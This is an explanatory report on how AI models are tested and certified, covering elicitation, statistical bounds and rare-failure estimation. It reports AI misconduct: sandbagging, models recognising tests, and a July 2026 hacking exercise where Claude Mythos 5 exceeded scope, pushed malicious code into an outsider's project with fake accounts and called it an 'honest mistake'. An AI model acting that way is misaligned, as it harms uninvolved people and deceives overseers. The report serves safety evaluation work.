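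Some evidence points the other way. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gained less from splitting a budget between separate attempts. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. Kimi K3's cost varied much more than its score, doubling from one scaffold to another.

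These findings are probably more consistent than they seem. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the programming tasks regardless of the scaffold, so better elicitation could add almost nothing to their scores. A model that lacks the skills for a task won't gain much either, because a scaffold can only help it use skills it already has. The gap should be largest for tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which are unfortunately the tasks a certifier needs to test to find out whether a model has just become dangerous.

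The best scaffold also differs between models. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce published research results using the original code. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 51% of the 39 tasks in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and on 95% in OpenAI's own Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, slightly better than in Anthropic's own scaffold. A certifier who used CORE-Agent for every model, to be fair, would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was about half as capable as Opus 4.6 at this work.

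### Models that hide a skill

So far the gaps have come from limited testing. A model might also perform below its ability because its developer trained it to, much as Volkswagen built cars to hide their real emissions. In principle, a model could do this on its own if it had reason to avoid looking dangerous. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) examines whether testers can recover a skill hidden in a model. The researchers trained models to answer well if the question contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. They then tried different methods of recovering the skill without the password. Because the password showed what each model could do, they could measure exactly how much each method had missed, which is impossible with an ordinary model.

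Further training on good worked examples was the most effective method. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one skill often unlocked others, even when the skills had different passwords.

Examples from a weaker model did not restore performance to its true level, however many the researchers used. On one task, explaining what was wrong with faulty code, even correct examples left performance well below that level, probably because the models had trouble imitating them. When the researchers had only weak examples but could tell good answers from bad ones, they used reinforcement learning to reward the good answers. This recovered most of the skill as long as the starting examples were not too weak.

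These were small models with an artificial lock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used larger models in a more realistic contest. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a second team tried to identify those two, at first without training the models. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

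The contest's results were more encouraging for recovering the skill than for detecting the deception. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Changing the prompts was unreliable, and training on other tasks did not work. The honest models sometimes improved after training too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

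Not knowing why the first score was low matters less for a capability label than for an investigation, because the certifier wants to know what the model can do and can simply report the higher score. But the certifier needs permission to train the model, and the lightest audits give only black-box access. Someone also has to supply a correct example of the dangerous task, which may be impossible for a skill beyond human ability. Taylor and colleagues add that real sandbagging might be harder to remove than a password lock.

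Detecting deception in models was still an unsolved problem in late 2026. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) describes tools that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They work better on some models than others, and often fail on kinds of deception they were not built for. A model that recognises that it is being tested raises related problems, mostly for claims about its behaviour.

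### When testing can limit the risk

No test can cover every method, but a label can make a narrower claim about what particular people could do with the model over a particular period. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when tests support such a claim. The basic idea is to test with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the people or model behaviour the certifier worries about.

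When the risk is misuse by people, a team of testers stands in for those people and needs at least as much skill, labour and access as they have. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists.

Unless the model and its surroundings stay the same, testers also have to repeat the work as scaffolds and training methods improve. This is manageable while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can respond if the new results are worse. Once the weights are public, the stand-in would have to match everyone doing AI research, which Redwood doubts any developer could achieve.

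A model that might hold back in tests needs a separate argument. The certifier can try to show that sandbagging is unlikely, or can train it away. Training works as an argument only if all of the following are true:

- A model that would hold back in the test would also hold back during training.
- The people who supply examples or grade answers are good enough for holding back to cost the model something.
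- The training actually removes the behaviour, instead of merely reducing it in the cases the trainers happened to use.

Redwood argued that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. That argument is now harder to make, because Taylor and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that frontier models already had many of the abilities sandbagging requires, such as adjusting their performance to look like a weaker system. Redwood does accept some remaining underperformance if the safety margin is large enough to cover it.

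Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions and have outside experts review the justifications. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability:

1. The testers have thought of all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
2. The test tasks are a good substitute for the real ones, so a model that fails the test would also fail at the real thing.
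3. The testers have brought out the model's capabilities adequately.

It is easy to forget that a test can miss a capability because it sets the wrong task. A model could fail a test of one attack method and succeed in the real world with a method the test didn't include. Giving the model more tokens on the same test would not reveal this.

Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for claims about future models. Three are like those above: that testers have anticipated new threats, chosen good tasks for the early-warning skills, and brought those skills out. The other four are that the early-warning skills must come before the dangerous ones, that the gap between them is big enough for someone to notice, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think several of these assumptions cannot be justified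 at present. A label should therefore include no claims about a model's successor.

Their view on misuse is closer to Redwood's than readers might expect from their general argument. They accept that testers could in principle outdo attackers, especially if only the testers can train the model and use it without safeguards. But they think current tests fall short of this, and that testers are much less likely to match a hostile government than to match an amateur. They are more pessimistic than Redwood about AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester had found.

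### A procedure for estimating the gap

Suppose a certifier has 100 hacking tasks and wants to know how many a well-funded criminal group could complete with a certain model. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow from the evidence above.

1. Sweep the token budget. The testers don't need a separate run for every budget. They can give each attempt the largest budget they can afford and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, as McFadyen and colleagues did. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000 at AISI's average price per run. Suppose the model solves 22 tasks within 5 million tokens, 26 within 10 million, 30 within 20 million and 34 within 40 million, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

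2. Check whether the curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and divide it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to get the gain per tenfold increase. They describe the remaining growth as weak if the result is below one percentage point. Here the last doubling added 4 points, which works out at about 13, so the curve is still rising steeply. If it does look flat, the testers should inspect the unsolved tasks for faults before they blame the model. Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro, including some whose tests rejected correct solutions.

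3. Bring in a second team. It should build its own scaffold without seeing the first team's work, and train the model further if it has access. It can also help the model past incidental obstacles on a few of the hardest tasks, such as a failed connection, as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends for finding the most a model can do. Suppose the second team gets the model to solve 38 tasks with the same 40 million tokens, including 26 that the first team had solved. Together they have shown that it can solve 46.

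The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many tasks both teams missed. The first team had found 26 of the second team's 38, or 68%. If it found the same share of all the tasks the model can solve at this budget, the total is about 34 ÷ 0.68, or 50. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. For capability tests, the estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy solutions and miss the obscure ones.

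4. Add a margin for the people the claim is about. If the criminal group could afford 160 million tokens per attempt, that is two more doublings, worth about 8 more tasks on the current trend. The estimate is now about 58, compared with the 34 that the first team alone would have reported. This assumes that the trend continues and that nobody invents a much better scaffold. If the weights are public, or if the testers could not train the model, the margin should be larger, and there is no agreed formula for how much. Turning the result into a claim with a stated level of confidence requires a further calculation, because 100 tasks are only a sample.

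5. Record the effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without this information only describes a particular test set-up. The record should give the model version, any safeguards that were active, the prompts, tools and scaffolds, any further training, the token limit, the number of attempts and whether the model received feedback. It should also give the hours each team spent, the total cost and the slope of the curve at the largest budget. With the slope, a later reader who can afford ten times as many tokens can at least work out roughly how far the old result is likely to be out.

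## Allowing for behaviour that changes with context

More effort in a capability test can only raise the estimate of what a model can do, but a new setting can make a behaviour more or less frequent. A coding assistant that deleted failing tests in 2% of trials might delete them in 20% of one customer's projects and in none of another's. Behaviour can change because of chance, small differences in wording, or how a customer has set the model up, or because the model detects that it is being tested. The effects of chance and wording are fairly easy to measure, but there is no reliable way yet to correct for a model detecting the test.

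### Repeats and rewordings

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants that need the same skill. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average for those five models fell to 86%.

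Small differences between models on a single try also became large when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by about 7 percentage points in the first case and 29 in the second.

If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The top models did better than that because their errors were clustered. Across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. In one family of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

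An average can hide bad behaviour that is concentrated in a few situations. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time might do so rarely in every situation, or always in three situations out of a hundred. A tester who runs one scenario a thousand times will probably miss those three, so it is usually better to spend the money on many scenarios with a few repeats of each. The label can then give both the average rate and the share of scenarios in which the model misbehaved at least once. A buyer who faces the same situation every day needs the second figure.

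The percentages themselves don't apply to safety, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. They also measured accuracy, such as whether a model counts mugs correctly, rather than propensity, such as whether it tends to delete tests.

### The customer's set-up

People who read a label rarely use the model exactly as the testers did. A firm that builds a product on the model writes standing instructions for it, connects it to tools and may train it further. The firm's customers may write in other languages or leave the model working for hours.

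Instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was about to attack an outsider's software project. When the model's notes made clear that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack to those notes, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The same instruction from a user might have had a different effect.

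Instructions also have gaps. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. It landed on a page about an unsolved killing and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but didn't mention submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip. Without a browser, the model could have written the tip but not sent it.

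A model's behaviour can also depend on earlier steps in a task, and a test made of single questions would miss this. When UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage AI safety research, it found no unprompted sabotage, but in 7% of cases Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage that had already begun. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 became more likely to describe its human target as simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence did not support that description.

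For language, the safest course is to test and grade each language separately, as MLCommons does with AILuminate. A label based on English tests should be marked as such. A model should be tested again after further training, since even a little training can change it a great deal. Taylor and colleagues ran a sandbagging contest in which one training example was enough to undo a model's underperformance.

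### Noticing the test

Test recognition can bias a result in either direction. If a model treats a scenario as fake, it may do things it would avoid if it treated the harm to people as real, and the test will overstate the danger. If it treats the scenario as a check on its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test will understate the danger.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI looked for both in 100 simulated hacking exercises by reading each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and every other model in less than 10%.

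In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, 45% of the time. The question may have prompted that answer, so the 45% figure doesn't prove that the model suspected a test during the run.

But models can also suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's awareness of tests as significant and not always put into words. When Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of the earlier Mythos Preview, they found signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behaviour tests, according to the notes in *Evaluation Awareness*. Counting only written remarks therefore probably underestimates how often models suspect a test.

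### The July 2026 incident

The exercise that AISI replayed had gone wrong in the last week of July 2026. AISI was testing how well seven models could hack, using "capture the flag" challenges in which a model tries to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in 10 of 122 runs, a model did something on the real internet that was outside the exercise. Mythos 5 was the model in nine of those 10 runs, out of 43 runs it made in total.

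In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then concluded that its target was getting software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and chose a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 got around GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted a change containing malicious code to the project. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches the victim through software the victim installs.

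Mythos 5 then emailed the developer to urge approval and used fake accounts to add pressure. When an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and tried to add the code again. It kept going until it ran out of tokens. The project never accepted the change, and AISI found no real harm.

Some of the challenges were faulty. Their instructions prohibited use of the network that a model needed for the intended solution, which may have encouraged models to look for another route. This fault doesn't excuse much, since customers also give models ambiguous or impossible tasks.

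### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI wanted to find out whether the model attacked them because it believed they weren't real. If so, the incident would reveal little about how the model treats people it knows to be real.

The replay used the summaries that scaffolds write during long tasks. The researchers made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access made up the replies from GitHub and other sites. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the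 exercise.

After about four edits, more than half of Mythos 5's answers stated that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, the model still attacked every time, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. Of the seven models whose results AISI reported, only Opus 5.5 never attacked. A certifier who wants to know whether a model will attack strangers should therefore give it the opportunity in a simulation, because its answers to questions about doing so are poor evidence.

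AISI thinks Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, even though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect the cause is training that favours finishing tasks, but their evidence is indirect because they don't know how the developers trained the models.

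The researchers used the 100 simulated exercises to test whether the behaviour went beyond this one case. In each exercise, they gave the model a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it, then recorded how far the model went in acting against outsiders.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
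| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but the scores don't support the same claim. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, and that difficulty might disappear in a product that already gives it an email address and a GitHub account. A label that printed only "0%" for both models would hide this difference.

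Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low because the model often ran out of room before the exercise ended. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always wrote that its tool results were fabricated, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

### Why newer models attacked less

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which came out after Mythos 5, have far lower rates. Anthropic and AISI both published their analyses on 23 October and disagreed about how much credit the newer models deserve.

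In Anthropic's own replays of the incident, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and the newer models did so between 0% and 13% of the time, according to Brinsa. Brinsa also writes that Anthropic doubts that the difference arose because models recognised the test. XenoSpectrum reports that the company thinks better alignment training may have contributed.

AISI found that the newer Anthropic models suspected their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, and that models that suspected this generally didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. The same suspicion may partly explain Opus 5.5's clean record in the replay.

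To see what AISI's alternative would require, suppose the newer models are no better than Mythos 5, so they attack in 60% of runs when they suspect nothing, and never attack when they suspect a test. To bring the overall attack rate down to 1%, they would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs. Because that share is so high, it is more likely that some of the improvement is real. But this rough calculation can't settle the matter, because nobody knows how often these models suspect a test without writing it down.

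The newer models mostly wrote that they held back because the attack was harmful or out of scope, which also supports Anthropic's interpretation. But a model that suspects its conduct is being tested might well write the same thing.

Where a replay starts may also matter. Anthropic counted how often models started the attack, while AISI's replay began when the malicious code was ready to submit. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still attacked often in AISI's replay. As in AISI's sabotage tests, models may be worse at abandoning a bad plan than at avoiding one. A label should therefore include the point in the task where the test began.

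Anthropic sells the newer models and has an obvious interest in the more flattering reading, though it also knows more about how it trained them. A label can avoid favouring either reading by printing an attack rate such as 1% alongside how often the model suspected a test.

### Two meanings of "low risk"

The same uncertainty affects broader claims about a developer's models. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July.

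"Low risk" can mean that a model would not do serious damage or that it could not. If the model is low risk because it could not, the claim gets weaker with every improvement in capability, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. A label that says "low risk" should give the main reason, so that readers can tell what kind of news would make the label out of date.

### Realistic tests, replays and monitoring

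An obvious way to keep models from recognising tests is to make the tests look more like ordinary work. When UK AISI made the settings for three Anthropic models more realistic, using real coding work as a comparison, the models less often considered that they might be in a test. This approach may work less well on newer models. GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that AISI excluded it from the replay results.

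Realistic tests can also harm outsiders. The July exercise was connected to the real internet, and a stranger had to fend off an attack as a result. AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its hacking tests. Testers who want a realistic setting now have to simulate it, and a capable model can look for flaws in the simulation. One model in AISI's exercises reasoned about whether GitHub's security certificate would pass a real cryptographic check.

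Replaying real work gives the model material that nobody invented for a test. A certifier could take a few hundred sessions from an existing product and have the new model continue them. The new model would still inherit someone else's plan, as the other models did when they continued from Mythos 5's summary. The simulator also has to generate everything that happens next, and old sessions can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet. Old sessions may also contain private information. AISI and Anthropic let only a few researchers on each side see the unredacted July transcripts.

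Monitoring after release avoids artificial settings because it covers real use, but it depends on finding the bad cases in an enormous record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates this difficulty, although the records it covers came mostly from tests and training. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth, from January, because the set left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no more cases as serious.

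A wide search still depends on the reviewer recognising a bad case. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Monitoring also finds harm only after it has happened. Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot monitor most of its use.

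### Behavioural claims that survive

A claim that a model did something bad is the kind most likely to stay true. For example, "In a July 2026 test, this model tried to plant malicious code in an uninvolved developer's project" will still be true next year. A label shouldn't omit such a finding just because the model believed its surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even then, since some models say they are in a simulation when they are in real use.

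A label can include a low rate of bad behaviour if it also describes the test conditions. For Opus 5, the label might read, "In 100 simulated hacking exercises with filters off, this model tried to attack an outsider in 1% of runs." The claim "This model does not attack outsiders" would go well beyond the evidence. The label should also include how often the model recognised that it was being tested. The number of runs limits how low a rate the testers can claim.

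Comparisons between models need the same scenarios, tools and starting point. They also need similar rates of test recognition, because a model that recognises tests more often may wrongly appear better behaved. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Opus 4.8 in the same exercises, and neither model often wrote that its tool results were fake, so the ranking of these two is somewhat reliable. A comparison of either with GPT-6 Astra is much less reliable.

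For many buyers, the most useful claim may be about permissions. Brinsa argues that approval should apply to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls. "This assistant cannot send an email until a member of staff approves it" is a claim about the product, and a tester can check it by trying to get an email sent without approval. The claim stays true even if the model behaves differently from one day to the next or recognises a test, provided that the control works against a model trying to get around it. Mythos 5 got past GitHub's sign-up checks, so the tester should have a capable model try to get around the control.

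## Calculating the strongest claim the tests support

A tester can check a rule about permissions directly by trying to break it. But most claims people want on a label are about how often a model fails or how much it can do, and those require a short calculation. Deciding what the result applies to is harder than calculating it.

### Six claims, from strongest to weakest

A set of tests can support several true claims and seem to support several false ones. The claims below are only roughly ordered, because a lower claim does not always follow from a higher one.

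| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Safe" | Good results for every harm, setting and user, including future ones |
| "Cannot do X" | An upper limit on what any method could get out of the model |
| "Fails less often than *p*" | Many independent trials that resemble real use, and a reliable way to spot failures |
| "Did not do X under effort E" | A complete record of the attempts and of the effort behind them |
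| "Scored better than model B under the same test" | The same tasks, tools, budget and grader for both, and a gap too large for chance |
| "Was tested by a stated procedure" | Proof that the testers followed the procedure |

No finite set of tests can support the first claim. The second is nearly as hard to support for a general-purpose model, because failed attempts don't establish an upper limit on what the model can do. Drafters should remove both from almost every label.

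The weakest claims are easy to support and easy to abuse. The claim that a model "was tested by a stated procedure" can be true even if the model failed every test, and the claim that it did better than another model can be true even if both are dangerous. Any label with either claim should include the results next to it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a good example of the fourth claim. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Without that warning, a reader could easily take the result to mean that Astra cannot mount such an attack.

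### The bound for zero failures

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and one trial has no influence on the next. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean result would be a surprising piece of luck. The upper confidence bound is the highest *p* at which the luck is still believable, and by convention testers draw the line at a 5% chance:

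(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 300 trials with no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. As a check, a model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about 4.9% of the time.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses |
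|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column is the rate multiplied by the number of uses. A clean result in 3,000 trials is compatible with anything from zero to 1,000 failures a day. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, so a label reading "fails 0.1% of the time" would also be wrong on this evidence.

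A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 trials. The failure counts even if it looks like a fluke. If the developer fixes the problem and the testers repeat the same 3,000 prompts, a clean second run doesn't support the 0.1% bound, because the developer has now fitted the model to the test. The testers need to use new prompts and set the number of trials before they start.

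Ordinary statistical software can badly understate uncertainty when no trial fails. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual way to calculate a standard error, which is to divide the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. With no failures, all the results are identical, so their standard deviation is zero and the software will report a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty, even after ten trials.

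The bound also depends on how reliably the grader, which is often another language model, catches failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound after 3,000 clean trials rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%. Certifiers can estimate the catch rate by giving the grader answers that people have already marked as failures.

They also need to define what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scored the same kind of output under narrower and broader definitions, some of which counted gibberish or a missing refusal as a failure. The ratio between one model's failure rate and another's changed with the definition.

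### Trials that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials were 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If a model always fails in 5% of all possible scenarios, a sample of 30 has a 21% chance of including none of those failing scenarios, and the model would then pass all 3,000 trials.

Testers can't tell from a clean result whether this has happened, because there are no failures to examine for a pattern. The cautious approach is to count each scenario once, however many times they repeated it. The bound is then about 3/30, or 10%, a hundred times higher than the one they probably hoped to print.

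Whether that is too cautious depends on what the label claims. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The average failure rate on those exact 30 scenarios is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, but the safe figure for the population they came from is 10%. Buyers care about the population, so the 10% figure is nearly always the honest one to report.

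The same distinction matters when no result is close to zero. In an analysis of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks, NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they are estimating and disclose their method's assumptions. NIST also demonstrates the generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. This method often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the questions.

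### Use that differs from the test

A bound applies only to the conditions tested, and a small change in them can matter more than thousands of extra trials. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. OpenAI reports that when the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the formula, its failure rate under those prompts was below 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about 11 times the bound.

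AISI saw a bigger change when it tested whether Astra would attack outsiders during simulated hacking exercises. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A certifier who tested only the clearer instructions could have printed a rate of 0.4%, but a customer who left out the sentence about internet access would have got a rate about 30 times as high.

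Another problem with Apollo's runs was that Astra often wrote that it was being evaluated, doing so in 41% and 51% of samples at the two highest reasoning settings. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Increasing the number of runs from 20,000 to 200,000 would have lowered the calculated bound without reducing this awareness.

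### An attacker who chooses the input

An average failure rate measures how often a model fails for people who aren't trying to make it fail, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who looks for the worst input and uses it repeatedly.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of a harmful request affects the chance of a harmful answer. They had a language model rewrite each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Microsoft's small open model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to the original wording about once in a million tries. For one of the rewrites, the estimated rate was 19%. Someone who tried that wording ten times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

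Repeating a request can also be enough to get a harmful answer. When Angell and colleagues took only the most predictable answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests when they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each.

A claim about attackers should therefore take the "under effort E" form, where E includes the attacker's methods and number of attempts. OpenAI reports one result almost in this form, for 1,810 selected attacks that hide malicious instructions in web pages, files and similar material. The security company Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27% for Sol. An attacker with a new kind of attack or 1,000 attempts might succeed much more often.

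Official guidance doesn't yet help much with this calculation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026, but the draft covers only automated benchmarks. It calls for confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov. A July guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI bodies, excludes adversarial tests of safeguards. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which anyone drafting a label has to do.

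### Estimating failures too rare to see

To show directly that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure. For long agent tasks, that could cost millions of dollars. Several research groups have recently found cheaper ways to estimate rare failures.

Most of these methods use importance sampling. The researchers alter the model so that it fails often, collect the failures, and then count each one for less. If a particular bad answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. In symbols, with *k* samples *x* from the altered model,

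estimated rate = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer. Angell and colleagues alter a model by pushing its internal activity in a harmful direction. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

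*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model fails when failures are rare. Safety training makes some words less likely at each point in an answer. ALE reverses this change and continues in the reverse direction until failures are common. It then picks a point where the failure rate is still rising steadily, measures the rate and its slope there, and extrapolates back to the real model.

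Reichherzer and colleagues' main example is a small model trained to write a password-style check that doesn't leak information through its running time. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures before or after the training, so testers could not tell whether it had helped. In 37 of 41 cases, ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured values. The method can estimate failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 using about 1,000 graded runs and a scan that needs no grading.

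*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion by training the altered model to produce the rare event. The method takes much less computation than direct sampling for such rare events, but it is not very precise. On GPT-2, a small, old model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were on average within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The main danger is that the altered model learns one way to fail and rarely produces the others, which can make the estimate far too low.

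All three methods need access to the model's internal workings or its exact word probabilities, which a certifier with only black-box access won't have. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids altering the model by moving the sampling budget towards half-finished answers that seem likely to go wrong, but it also uses the model's internal activity to identify them.

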